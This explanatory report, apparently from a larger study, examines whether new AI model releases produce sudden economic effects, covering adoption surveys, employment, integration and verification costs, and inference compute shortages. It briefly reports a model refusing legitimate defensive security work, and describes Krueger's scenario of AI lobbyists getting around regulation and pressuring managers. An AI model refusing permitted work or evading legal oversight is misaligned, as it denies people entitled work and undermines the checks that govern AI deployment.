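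Company profits have changed less than any of these measures. In McKinsey's survey, 37% of respondents said AI had contributed to their organisation's operating profit, about the same share as a year earlier. This figure counts organisations with any benefit, so it would not change if the benefit doubled at all of them. But the share reporting a large effect was also flat, at about 6%. Nearly three quarters of the organisations reporting a large effect had fundamentally redesigned their workflows, compared with a quarter of the others. They seem to have gained most from reorganising, like the factories that rearranged their machines around electric motors. The link may instead arise because successful firms can more easily afford to reorganise.

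### Whether use jumps after a release

If a new model set off a rush to adopt AI, more firms would use it than had planned to. According to a US Bureau of Economic Analysis paper described by TechInformed, just over 20% of firms in the last quarter of 2025 expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were using it in the second quarter of 2026. Adoption ended up about where firms had expected, even though Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in between.

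But the Census series counts each firm once, however heavily it uses AI. A new AI model could transform work at firms that already use AI without changing the number of firms counted, as Chen's model of AI adoption also implies.

Demirer and colleagues found signs of such a jump among developers who adopted Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, within three weeks of its launch in early 2025. The tool's effect on their commits stabilized while Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 were Anthropic's best models, then rose sharply after Opus 4.5 replaced them in November. Growing experience is a less likely explanation, because an earlier group who used an autocomplete tool with an unchanged model showed no similar rise. Demirer and colleagues also cite a study of Cursor, a code editor, in which messages to agents rose by 44% after the release of Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

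The data on Claude Code end in December 2025 and cover only about a month after the release. Agents also take more skill to manage than autocomplete, so autocomplete users had less to learn and are an imperfect comparison group.

He and colleagues could not find a separate effect of new models in their company's records. They tested for jumps after three releases and after an invented release in August 2025, when no new model came out. The invented release appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones, so their method was picking up the general rise in AI use. They also didn't know when each developer had switched models. However, the share of pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written rose most steeply after Opus 4.5 and eventually reached about 90%. A release may have abruptly changed who wrote the code, while the amount of code the company accepted continued to rise gradually.

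Anthropic's revenue is the strongest evidence for a jump in AI use across the economy. Its annualised revenue was $14 billion in February 2026, over $30 billion in April and over $47 billion in May. It is rare for a company's revenue to more than triple in three months, and the surveys of firms and workers show no such growth.

The three figures nevertheless fit a smooth curve. Constant growth of 50% a month would turn $14 billion in February into $31.5 billion in April and about $47 billion in May. The growth is extremely fast, but the figures are too far apart to show whether it came in a burst after a particular release. The speed matters for the argument about friction either way, because people who need a year to respond gain little from smooth growth if the amount triples every three months.

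Revenue can also grow much faster than the work customers get done. At He and colleagues' company, monthly spending on Claude Code per developer rose about twentyfold between July 2025 and April 2026, from $42 to $856, while pull requests per developer rose only 1.7-fold, so spending per pull request rose more than tenfold. Agents that work for hours use far more computing power than a chatbot answering a question, and Anthropic charges many customers by usage.

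Some of the growth may have come from customers switching from competitors, which raises Anthropic's revenue but not total AI use. New data centres may also have let the company serve existing demand. Annualised revenue is a short period's sales scaled up to a year, so a busy month of experiments can look like a lasting change. Anthropic's figures are good evidence that heavy users can increase their spending within weeks, but they are a poor measure of how quickly the effects reach everyone else.

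Better data on jumps may soon come from a survey that will ask American adults the same core questions every month. Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026) describes the survey's October 2026 wave. Epoch changed several questions from its March and July polls, so comparing newer results with those polls could repeat the problem in the Census series.

### Jobs

Large effects should appear in employment data even if they do not appear in productivity figures. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), an August update to a Stanford University study, finds no general loss of jobs. But employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. A separate analysis by Wu finds no spike in graduate unemployment.

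Both findings can be true, because unemployment counts only people who are looking for work and have none. If a graduate can't find a programming job and becomes a teacher or stays at university for another degree, employment in programming falls but unemployment doesn't rise. Chen's warning that firms may first respond to AI by not creating jobs also fits a gap that is largest among young people, who depend on new openings.

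The 19% gap may have other causes too. Technology companies hired unusually large numbers of people during the pandemic and then cut back, and many of the most exposed occupations are in that industry. The gap is also a difference between groups, so it does not mean that 19% of these young workers lost their jobs.

Employers have expected AI to shrink their workforces faster than it has. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents thought AI would reduce their organisation's workforce within a year. A year later, only 14% said it had. The share expecting cuts in the coming year has since risen to 39%. The earlier overestimate is a reason to doubt this forecast, but it doesn't guarantee that cuts will continue to lag expectations.

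### Harm by a few users

These surveys are all designed to measure typical users and would miss serious harm caused by a few people. Suppose one American worker in 100,000 used AI to commit a serious crime. A sample of 14,000 workers, the largest worker sample mentioned here, would have only a 13% chance of including one of them, and that person would be unlikely to admit it. Even if all of these criminals were new to AI, they would raise the share of workers using it by only 0.001 percentage points.

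Harmful uses of AI might barely raise adoption figures, because a person who has used a chatbot for years to write emails and now uses it to break into a hospital's network was already counted as a user. Company records can also miss harmful use, because a developer who steals data with an agent may submit no more pull requests than usual.

Surveys are also too infrequent to catch sudden harm. The Census Bureau collects answers every two weeks, and most of the others run quarterly or yearly. An attack as fast as the Slammer worm could do all its damage between two rounds without changing the average adoption rate.

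## Whether integration costs fall as AI becomes more capable

Surveys show how firms respond to the models they have now. If the next model takes as much work to integrate and check as the last one did, the slow adoption of recent years is a fair guide to what will follow a capability jump. But if better models can do part of that work themselves, a capability jump also shortens the delays that would have made its impact gradual.

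### The drop-in worker

Krueger makes the boldest version of this argument in *The real AI deploys itself*. He accepts that friction will matter for the foreseeable future, but his claim is about "real AI", which he defines as AI at least as good as top human scientists. He argues that firms can already reduce many obstacles to adoption by hiring enough experts, but that such experts are scarce and real AI would make them plentiful.

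The AI would learn a job the way a new employee does, by shadowing colleagues and asking about their work. An AI company could send a prospective customer free AI consultants to plan the change, then offer a free one-month trial of an "AI workforce". AI salespeople would address managers' doubts, and managers who still refused would come under pressure once their competitors adopted AI. AI lobbyists would resist regulation or find ways around it. Krueger cites Uber as a precedent, because it broke laws to expand quickly and soon had so many loyal customers that opposing it seemed politically unwise.

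By definition, a system that outperforms the best consultants and lobbyists will be good at removing the obstacles they remove. It may do less about delays that even the best people cannot shorten, such as a new employee's wait for a login or a lobbyist's wait for parliament to vote. Krueger also points out that transistors are over a million times faster than neurons, but a model needs an enormous number of transistor operations for each step of reasoning, so it doesn't think a million times faster.

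He concedes that people can also add friction, for example when a non-profit exposes a company for breaking the rules. He expects them to do this more as AI becomes more important, but not enough, because AI companies can use their technology before the people who want to slow it down can.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, described a "drop-in remote worker" in *From GPT-4 to AGI* (June 2024), part of his series *Situational Awareness*. He compared GPT-4 to a clever new hire who arrived five minutes ago and has not read the company's documents or spoken to the team. To become a colleague, a model would need that background knowledge and the ability to work on one problem for weeks and use a computer as people do. Aschenbrenner expected something like this by 2027, though he acknowledged that regulation could slow its use in medicine and law.

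He argues that models that fall short of the drop-in worker take a lot of tedious work to integrate. If models improve faster than firms can do that work, the drop-in worker will arrive before firms have got much value from earlier models, and the jump in economic value could be "somewhat discontinuous". Friction would then have delayed the effects of several generations of models, and much of the impact would arrive at once.

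A common reply is that weaker systems will come first, and that large companies and new ones will find them worth the effort of integrating long before a model can join a firm like an employee. On this view, by the time such a drop-in worker arrives, those companies will have changed how they work, governments will have seen the early effects, and the economy will have largely adapted. The results from Mertens and colleagues fit this picture, since they show progress that was fast but that people could anticipate. Newer models beat older ones by about the same amount on long tasks as on short ones, and the average failure rate halved every 2.2 to 2.8 years.

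Adapting to weak agents includes giving them access to email, files and payment systems. A stronger agent can then use the same access from its first day.

Krueger's argument may also be circular. Models may be able to learn many jobs only by doing them in real firms, in which case friction would slow the improvement that is supposed to remove it. Krueger answers that good scientists learn a lot from a few well-chosen experiments, and that real AI would too. Current models learn much less efficiently, so for now the objection probably holds except in fields such as programming, where a computer can check the results.

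### Connections and data

Integration cost has six main parts: connections and data, redesign of work, verification, permissions and security, liability and regulation, and staff training. Better models probably lower the cost of connections the most. A firm with a 15-year-old expenses system used to need a programmer to link it to anything new. An AI agent that can read the screen and operate the mouse and keyboard may be able to use the system without a link.

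XLANG Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests this ability on 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours. In one, the agent has to claim travel expenses through an outdated web portal. It must follow a manual, match receipts to emails and bank records, find an employee's details in an old report, deal with a relevant email that arrives halfway through, and ask the user about an inconsistency.

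In the June 2026 results, the best agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the tasks. With partial credit for unfinished work, its average score was 54.8%. The same model had scored 83.5% on an earlier version of the test, in which a typical task takes a person about two minutes. The agents could generally operate the software. They failed because they forgot instructions, missed new information or guessed when they should have asked, which are problems of reliability rather than integration.

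Scores have risen since. On the tasks that work offline, OpenAI reports a partial score of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra at about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% at about 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. Steel.dev's leaderboard lists a partial score of 77.9% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, but the model completed only 41.7% of the tasks in full, and Anthropic had changed some of the tasks and the grading for that run. Epoch AI charts full completion, which is more useful to an employer because a task such as an expense claim has little value until it is finished.

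If old software is too awkward to connect, AI may be able to rewrite it. Bun is a toolkit for running and testing JavaScript programs. In 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used Claude to translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust in 11 days. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how 64 copies of Claude, working in parallel, rewrote 535,496 lines in about two days. Every change had to pass two reviews that looked for faults, but none of the new code compiled (turned into a working program) at first, and Claude needed about 12 more hours to fix some 1,600 errors.

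The new version of Bun was good enough to use. In July the programmer Simon Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust files inside Anthropic's coding agent and concluded that this version was running on millions of devices.

Firms often put off replacing old software because the work is slow and risky, so the Bun rewrite is evidence that better models can lower integration costs. But it is close to a best case. Sumner (2026) discloses in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that Anthropic had bought Bun in December 2025 and that he used a version of Claude Fable 5 the company had not yet released. He also knew the program thoroughly, while a hospital may have nobody left who knows its record system that well.

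PYMNTS, a research and news company that covers payments, surveyed senior technology executives at companies with at least $1 billion in annual revenue. Of these executives, 71% said their own organisation limited AI's performance more than the technology did, while 11% said the technology was the greater limit. The obstacles they named included data quality (63%), budgets (49%), governance processes (48%) and unclear ownership of business processes (46%). They most often chose integration with existing systems as the single biggest obstacle, but only 19% did so.

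These executives may not be the best judges. Nearly all (99%) were very or extremely confident that their data governance could support AI, yet 85% said their data was at least somewhat fragmented. Epoch also tested models on its own staff's work, and they failed even though the organisation was eager to use them. Even if the executives are right about today's obstacles, we can't infer from their answers which ones the next model will remove. A capable agent could probably reconcile two conflicting customer lists, but it could not recover a fact that nobody had recorded or settle which department owned the lists.

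Narayanan and Kapoor note in AI as Normal Technology that developers have begun helping customers put their products to use, which is better evidence that models do not yet integrate themselves. OpenAI's "Forward Deployed Engineers" work with companies such as the tractor maker John Deere, and directly with farmers, on uses such as personalised advice about pesticides. OpenAI would have little reason to assign engineers to this work if its models could do it alone. Krueger could reply that real AI would supply this scarce expert labour. If he is right, the number of engineers needed per customer should fall as models improve.

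### Verification

Sumner could trust his new code because he had an unusually good way to check it. In a passage Willison quotes, he asks how anyone can review a change that adds a million lines. Part of his answer was a set of tests containing a million individual checks, which worked whatever language the program was written in. He still spent most of the 11 days reading the agents' output for problems and adjusting their procedure. Most office work has no such tests, and it is hard to see how anyone could write them for something like a marketing plan.

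Without them, work that costs little to produce can still be expensive to use. Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per attempt on OSWorld 2.0, or about $350 per completed task, and a firm would have to check which attempts had succeeded, since only about a fifth did. Simular, a company that helped create the benchmark, claims that its own agent completes 28.25% of tasks at $15.70 per attempt, or about $56 per completed task. If that claim holds up, the cost of producing a finished task has fallen by more than 80%, but a person still has to check every attempt. The agents in the original test did little of this checking themselves, spending less than 7% of their effort on recovering from and repairing mistakes.

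More accurate models eventually make some checking unnecessary. Suppose a check costs $10 and catches every error, while an uncaught error costs $500. Checking is worthwhile as long as the model makes an error in more than one task in 50. Once a new model does better than that, the firm saves money by not checking at all. If an uncaught error would cost $1 million, the firm should keep checking until the model makes an error in fewer than one task in 100,000.

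The firm also has to know the error rate. About 150 tasks in a row without an error give 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 50, by a standard statistical rule. Showing with the same confidence that it is below one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 tasks. A cautious firm would have to repeat the test for each new model, because the old model's record is weak evidence of how often the new one will make mistakes. Better models can therefore make verification costs fall sharply for minor tasks while hardly reducing them where mistakes are most dangerous.

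### Permissions, rules and people

Permissions and security may take more work as models improve, since an agent that can do more can also do more damage. OpenAI added extra safety checks to GPT-6 Astra because the model is so good at hacking, and warned customers that these checks can sometimes slow, pause or stop legitimate work. When the checks interrupt a task in ChatGPT, the user may have to review an action before continuing, while in software that customers have built on the model, the task stops. Astra also refuses advanced security work, such as demonstrating that a flaw can be exploited, even though defenders need to do this.

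Firms have their own reasons to be careful, including recent incidents in which agents reached external systems. In the OSWorld 2.0 tests, one agent uploaded a project as instructed but accidentally exposed a secret access key stored in it.

Better behaviour could reverse this trend. OpenAI's internal safety test for computer use consists of tasks chosen to provoke misbehaviour. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 22.0% on it and Astra scored 2.4%, where lower is better. If that means mishaps are about nine times rarer, and if losses grow in proportion to access, a firm could give Astra access to nine times as much before its expected losses returned to their old level. But OpenAI designed the test and ran it on its own model, so a bank's security team will probably want independent evidence.

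Liability and regulation depend much less on how good the model is. A doctor who follows an AI model's advice is still subject to malpractice law and professional codes, however accurate the model. Narayanan and Kapoor cite air traffic control, which still relies on mid-20th-century technology despite the enormous cost of not modernising. Large potential gains have not been enough to make the responsible institutions act. AI can help a company prepare an application for approval, but the regulator still has to decide on it. AI could also help a company prolong a legal dispute while continuing the disputed business, much as Uber did, in which case existing law would delay the company less.

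More capable AI reduces some of the costs of redesigning work. A drop-in AI worker could start in an existing job, so the firm would get some benefit before reorganising. But factories gained most from electric motors after rearranging their machines, and offices may likewise gain most from AI after they reorganise. A model can draft a plan for merging two departments in minutes, but their heads still have to agree on which of them will run the new one, and that may take as long as it does today.

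Staff training probably gets cheaper as AI becomes more capable, though partly because of better product design. Hardly any ChatGPT users chose reasoning models until GPT-5 began selecting the type of model automatically. Their use then rose sharply, without anyone having to learn what they were for. But staff may need more training to use agents that work alone for hours, because they have to learn how to delegate and supervise.

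### When automation pays

Research on computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images, provided an early measurement of how much setup costs limit automation. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* summarises the work, which was done by a team that included economists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The team identified 414 work tasks that computer vision could at least partly take over, asked people who do those tasks how accurate a system would have to be, and compared the cost of building it with 2022 wages. About 80% of the tasks were technically possible to automate, but only 23%, measured by pay, were also worth automating.

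If a small bakery employs five bakers who each earn $48,000 a year and spend 6% of their time inspecting ingredients, automating the inspections would save about $14,000 a year. That is far less than the cost of a custom vision system. An industrial bakery could spread the same cost over many more bakers.

In the original study, a firm had to automate a task fully or not at all. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, allowed for partial automation. Good accuracy may be fairly cheap, but near-perfect accuracy can cost many times more, so a firm often does best to let AI handle part of a task and leave the rest to people. They estimate that individual firms could profitably automate work that accounts for about 11% of the pay for vision tasks. The two studies used different methods, so the difference between their estimates does not show that automation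 became less attractive after the first study.

Both estimates are now mainly of historical interest. They describe systems that each firm had to adapt with its own training data, whereas today's general-purpose models can interpret many images without special training. The Brookings article argued that ready-made models would still need customising, and that is probably still true for demanding work such as medical scans. But the 23% figure is not a reliable estimate of how much office work is worth automating today.

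The study's findings about costs are more durable. If one supplier served a whole industry at competitive prices, automation would be worthwhile for as much as 88% of the pay, because thousands of firms would share the cost of a single system. When each firm builds its own, costs have to fall exponentially for the worthwhile share to rise steadily, because tasks differ so much in value. Some would not justify a $1,000 system, while others would justify one costing $100 million.

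### Switching to a new model

Most integration costs are one-time, so a firm can often adopt a later model by changing a setting. Software companies that build on OpenAI's models, for example, select Astra by putting its name in their requests. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, announced on launch day that it was integrating Astra. Its customers did not need to build anything new to benefit.

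There are few public figures on how quickly existing users switch, but the effect of GPT-5's automatic selection suggests that defaults matter a great deal. OpenAI chose the opposite default for large organisations when it launched Astra, leaving access off until an administrator enabled it, so each organisation could adopt it at its own pace. Developers can therefore add or remove friction quickly and easily by changing the default.

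Switching models still costs money, because a careful firm tests the new model before relying on it. Suppose testing costs $10,000, while a firm with no agents would have to spend $150,000 on integration, and both firms expect to use the model for two years. The firm with agents gains from switching if the new model is worth over $5,000 a year more than the old one, while the firm without agents needs the model to be worth more than $75,000 a year in total. A modest improvement can therefore spread quickly among existing users and have no effect on other firms.

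### When many firms reach the threshold together

Even a gradual fall in integration costs affects each firm suddenly, because the firm either goes ahead with a project or doesn't. Suppose a project would save a firm $100,000 a year for two years before the system needs replacing. If integration costs $300,000, the firm would lose $100,000, so it rejects the project. If a new model halves the integration cost to $150,000, the firm would gain $50,000, so it accepts.

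Suppose 1,000 firms face the same integration cost, and their two-year savings from adopting are spread evenly between $150,000 and $300,000. At a cost of $300,000, almost none would adopt. If a single release halved the cost, almost all would. If the cost fell by 5% a quarter, it would take nearly three and a half years to halve, and between 5% and 10% of the firms would adopt each quarter. When a single release halves the cost, friction makes the rise in adoption more sudden, because the high cost has kept out firms that would otherwise have adopted at different times.

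The result depends on how similar the firms are. If their two-year savings ranged from $1,000 to $100 million, as widely as the values in the computer-vision study, with equal numbers of firms in each tenfold band, halving the cost would raise adoption only from about 50% to 56%. Savings across the whole economy probably vary more like this, so national adoption may still rise gradually. Firms in a single trade can be much more alike. Thousands of dental practices of similar size may use the same appointment software, and if its supplier adds an AI receptionist, the integration cost falls for all of them in the same week.

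Firms can also adopt at the same time because they expect costs to fall. Suppose instead that the firm with the $100,000 project would pay $180,000 for integration today but expects a new model to cut that to $90,000 in six months. If it starts now, it nets $20,000. If it waits and the system still needs replacing on the original date, it loses $50,000 of savings but nets $60,000. Waiting is better even though the project is already profitable, and every firm that makes the same calculation will wait for the same release.

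Firms that decide to adopt AI in the same week will start using it at different times, because some have longer security reviews and installers can serve only a limited number of customers at once. A model that does the installation itself would remove the queue for installers, but not the security reviews.

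## Inference compute as a limit on how much a new model can do

A firm that has connected a model to its systems, tested it and trained its staff still needs computing power to run it. If a new model could do the work of a hundred million people, but the world had only enough chips for it to do the work of five million, most of the impact would wait, however eager users were. Other frictions slow each user separately, while a shortage of computing power limits total use without determining who gets to use the model first.

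### How a model produces an answer

Models read and write text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. A model answers a request in two stages. During prefill, it processes the whole input at once and stores intermediate results in the key-value (KV) cache. During decoding, it writes the answer one token at a time and reads the cache for each token so it doesn't have to reprocess the input.

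Prefill is mostly arithmetic, so processor speed limits it. Decoding needs less arithmetic but moves a lot of data, because the chips must fetch the model's parameters and the cache from memory for every token. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which data can move between the memory and the processors, therefore usually limits decoding.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) works through an example with Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, on a rack of 72 linked Nvidia GB200 chips. The parameters take up 500 gigabytes and the rack can move 576 terabytes a second, so fetching them once takes about 0.87 milliseconds. The parameters are fetched once per token, so the fetches for a 1,000-token response take 0.87 seconds. This time is the same whether the rack serves one user or several hundred, because each fetch helps produce every user's next token. Providers therefore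 process many users' requests in one batch.

Suppose B users each send 8,000 tokens and receive 1,000. Before any real-world losses, moving the data takes 869 + 0.5B milliseconds and the arithmetic takes 1.5B milliseconds. The rack can do both at once by starting on new requests while it writes answers to earlier ones, so the total time in milliseconds is whichever is longer:

T = max(869 + 0.5B, 1.5B)

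One user takes about 0.87 seconds of the rack's time, and 869 users together take 1.3 seconds. Beyond 869 users, the rack's arithmetic speed becomes the limit, and adding users slows everyone down without increasing the rack's total output.

Batching helps less with long tasks, because users share the parameters but each has a separate cache. In Epoch's example, the cache takes up about 35 kilobytes per token of context. To generate each new token, the chips fetch about 0.3 gigabytes from a user's cache when the context is 8,500 tokens long, and about 4.5 gigabytes when it is 128,000 tokens long. For 870 users with contexts of the longer length, the caches would total nearly four terabytes, almost eight times as much data as the parameters.

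Agents build up long contexts as they read files and run programs. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models and hardware, describes a typical pattern in which tool results lengthen the context, the agent writes only a few hundred tokens, and the model receives the same material again at every turn. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* reports that over 85% of agents' tokens on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, come from cached material. Reusing a cache avoids most of the prefill, but the chips still have to store the cache and fetch it for every new token.

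Long sessions can also fill the memory. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, notes that operators then have to move caches to slower memory or to disk. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) points out that a system that has run out of memory may still have unused processing power and bandwidth. An agent waiting for a program to finish may occupy memory that another agent could use.

### What the newest chips could serve

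Epoch extended its example to all 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025, which provided roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power. The calculation includes a common shortcut: a small model guesses several tokens ahead and the large one checks them together, which raises total output by 1.6 to 2 times. Epoch then compared its theory with 111 test runs and concluded that real systems achieve about 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated bandwidth. This cut its estimate for a GB200 rack from 640,000 output tokens a second to 400,000.

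Epoch also required at least 35 tokens a second for each user, roughly the slowest speed that people find acceptable. Dividing its capacity estimates by 35 gives the number of answers the chips could generate at once.

| Input for every 1,000 tokens of output | Output tokens per second | Simultaneous streams |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens (general use) | 20 billion | about 570 million |
| 25,000 tokens (average coding-agent request) | 6 billion | about 170 million |
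| 128,000 tokens (long agent task) | 500 million | about 14 million |

The same chips can therefore produce forty times as much text in short exchanges as in long tasks. Epoch estimates that Google's services, probably the largest source of AI text, produce about 130 million output tokens a second. That is less than 1% of the capacity for short requests but about a quarter of the capacity for the longest ones.

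The lowest figure may be too low for agents, because Epoch assumes that the chips process all 128,000 tokens from scratch for every request, while a real agent can reuse most of its cache. Other assumptions make the estimates too high. Some of the chips sold by the end of 2025 were not yet running, and developers need many of them for training. Kimi K2.6 is only about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5 was in August 2025, and Epoch guesses that it is much smaller than GPT-5.5, so a leading model would probably produce fewer tokens on the same hardware.

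### Supply and demand

Epoch AI expects the number of tokens the world's chips can serve, for a model of fixed size, to grow by a factor of 3.4 a year, the same rate as the chips' total arithmetic speed. Memory bandwidth is growing slightly faster, by a factor of 4.0 to 4.5 a year according to a separate Epoch estimate that counts chips when they ship.

Demand appears to be growing much faster than supply. The number of tokens Google processes has risen about tenfold in a year, and Exponential View, a research newsletter, estimates similar growth across all providers. If these rates continued, demand would catch up with supply in just over two years, even if it started at a tenth of that level.

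Epoch also estimated how much software developers alone might use. Apple reportedly allows some engineers up to $300 of tokens a day, and Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month. If every developer who uses AI daily did so at these rates, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. The higher figure is eight times the capacity for the longest tasks but within the capacity for average coding requests. Developers alone could therefore use most of the newest chips even if AI improved no further.

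But the tenfold growth is in tokens that providers served, so supply must have kept up. Providers must have had spare chips, bought more or used more efficient models, and Epoch thinks efficiency may explain much of the growth. Token counts can also overstate the need for hardware. Agents on OpenRouter used 14 times as many tokens in August 2026 as in February, but nearly all the relative growth came from cached material, which takes much less computation to process than new text.

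Inference capacity for agents has recently grown faster than Epoch AI projected. Epoch's *Our latest work* reports that it grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the chips' arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold. According to a Russian trade-press article, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), the 4.6-fold estimate compares the second quarters of 2025 and 2026 and has a 90% range of 4.2 to 5.1. It applies to agents with 262,000 tokens already in the cache and about 1,000 new ones per request. On this kind of work, one GB300 can do as much as eight of Nvidia's older H200 chips.

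In a test with a newer model, Kimi K3, the GB300 achieved only about half the speed Epoch calculated. The growth estimate could still be right if Epoch overestimated the speed of older chips by a similar factor. Epoch expects growth to slow, partly because Nvidia's next system should outperform the GB300 by only about 2.2 times.

Shortages of parts could also slow growth in computing capacity. Epoch AI found that four chip designers, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, used over 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory in 2025 and a similar share of the advanced packaging that joins this memory to processors. They can't get much more by outbidding other industries, so growth depends on new production. According to Tom's Hardware, the memory maker Micron expects shortages of memory and storage to worsen in 2027 and 2028.

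### Why the limit is tightest for the newest model

A new AI ability usually starts out expensive and quickly becomes cheap. In a September 2026 report summarised in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, Luke Emberson and David Roodman estimate that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year.

For each date, they look for the cheapest model that reaches a given score on one of five tests of mathematics, science and games. They calculate cost from the number of tokens a model uses and the price of each token. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* gives an example from GPQA Diamond, a test of doctoral-level science. OpenAI's o3 reached a certain score for about $0.30 a question, and less than 18 months later GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for $0.0004 a question.

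In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that the price of a given level of performance fell more slowly, by five- to tenfold a year. They also found that much of the progress on leading benchmarks came from models that cost more to run. A large new model can therefore be hard to supply even as last year's abilities become much cheaper.

Emberson and Roodman find that the cost of a level of performance falls fastest when that level is new, by about 66% a quarter, and that the rate slows to 32% after two years. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* reports that this may be because a developer can charge extra for a new ability until competitors catch up. In that case, part of the fall is lost profit rather than a reduction in the chips the ability needs. But engineers also learn to run a model more efficiently, and developers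 later train smaller models that can do the same work.

OpenAI gave an example of these efficiency gains in July 2026, when it cut the prices of two GPT-5.6 models three weeks after launch. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) notes that such cuts often take months. In a passage quoted by Willison, OpenAI says that better kernels, the low-level programs that run a model's calculations on the chips, reduced serving costs by 20%, which means the same chips could do 25% more work. GPT-5.6 Sol had helped to write the kernels, so the model helped to ease the compute limit on its own use, as Krueger would expect.

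The kernels explain only a small part of the 80% cut in Luna's price per input token. Other efficiency gains probably helped, and Axios mentions pressure from cheap Chinese open-weight models. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6* claims that Luna matches the leading models of a year earlier at about 6% of the cost per task. That would be a 17-fold fall in a year, somewhat faster than Epoch's average.

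These rates give a rough idea of how long a shortage might last. Suppose that on release day, demand for a new ability is 20 times what the developer can supply. If demand stayed the same and serving costs fell as fast as the prices Epoch reports, the developer could meet all of it on the same budget after about 14 months at the average rate, or eight months at the faster initial rate. The wait would be shorter if the developer bought more chips and longer if demand grew.

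Such a forecast could easily be wrong. Epoch has only three years of data, models that score well on tests may not do office work as well, and users don't always switch when a cheaper model appears.

The delay from a compute shortage matters most to users who are otherwise ready for the model. A software company that already runs agents may hit the limit on the first day. A hospital that needs four years to approve a tool will hardly notice a one-year shortage, because the two delays overlap.

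### How many agents could run

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI could use GPT-5 to produce as much output as 7 million human workers, on tasks the model could already do. The 90% range was 400,000 to around 300 million.

Epoch first estimated how many tokens OpenAI could produce each day. About 44% of OpenAI's computing power went to running models, enough for 10 to 100 trillion tokens, depending on GPT-5's size and how efficiently the chips ran. A second estimate, based on ChatGPT's message traffic, was about 20 trillion. Combining the two methods gave a central estimate of 19 trillion.

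The number of tokens that equals a day's work is harder to estimate. People think at about 380 words a minute, or roughly 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. By that measure, OpenAI could run the equivalent of about 80 million workers. But in METR's tests, GPT-5 used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour, which implies only 2.4 to 24 million workers. The number also depends on the kind of work. GPT-5 can translate a text with far fewer tokens than a person thinking at 380 words a minute would use to translate it.

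Even the central estimate is more than three times the staff of the world's largest employer, though the world's workforce is hundreds of times larger than the estimate. GPT-5 couldn't do most people's whole jobs, so the estimate is a measure of capacity to do certain tasks, not a forecast that 7 million people will lose their jobs.

A year later, Epoch estimated that the memory shipped with AI chips through 2027 could support between 33 million and 171 million agents at once on leading models, or billions on efficient open models. The choice of model alone changes the estimate more than tenfold. Larger models need more memory for their parameters, and longer tasks need more for their caches. Running each agent faster also leaves less bandwidth for the others.

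The two estimates measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show how fast capacity is growing. The first covers one company and converts a day's output into human working days. The second covers chips worldwide and counts agents running at the same moment. An agent running nonstop works 168 hours a week, about as many as four full-time employees, but it may spend some of that time on failed attempts.

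The amount of work a model can do depends on how fast each copy runs as well as how many copies there are. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company will be able to use 6% of its computing power to run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person. If thinking speed were all that mattered, those copies would equal 50 million people. The forecast assumes large efficiency gains that may not happen.

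Developers may already have much of the hardware they need to run a new model when it is ready. *Counting AGIs*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, quotes a prediction by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that the resources used to train a powerful model will be able to run millions of copies of it. After a large training run, a company can use the same chips to serve the model, though it then has fewer for training the next one.

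### The shortages of 2026

In 2026, Anthropic reduced its customers' usage quotas at peak hours and encouraged them to work at other times. Such a quota may delay a subscriber's work only until the evening, but higher prices can exclude people for longer. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the hourly price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30% in early 2026. It names Anthropic and OpenAI as the most likely causes, because both were rapidly securing more capacity.

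Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre owned by its competitor xAI, and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 has the computing power of about 300,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Anthropic probably had the equivalent of at least a million H100s at the end of 2025, so Colossus 1 alone could have increased its capacity by up to 30%. Epoch estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from about $3 billion in the first.

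Inference capacity can arrive in large steps. If a developer has been turning customers away, a new data centre lets it serve many of them in the same few weeks. The shortage then delays part of the impact without making it more gradual.

The shortage also became part of a dispute over Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released only to a limited group, citing safety. OpenAI told investors that Anthropic was holding the model back because it lacked computing power, which Amodei denied.

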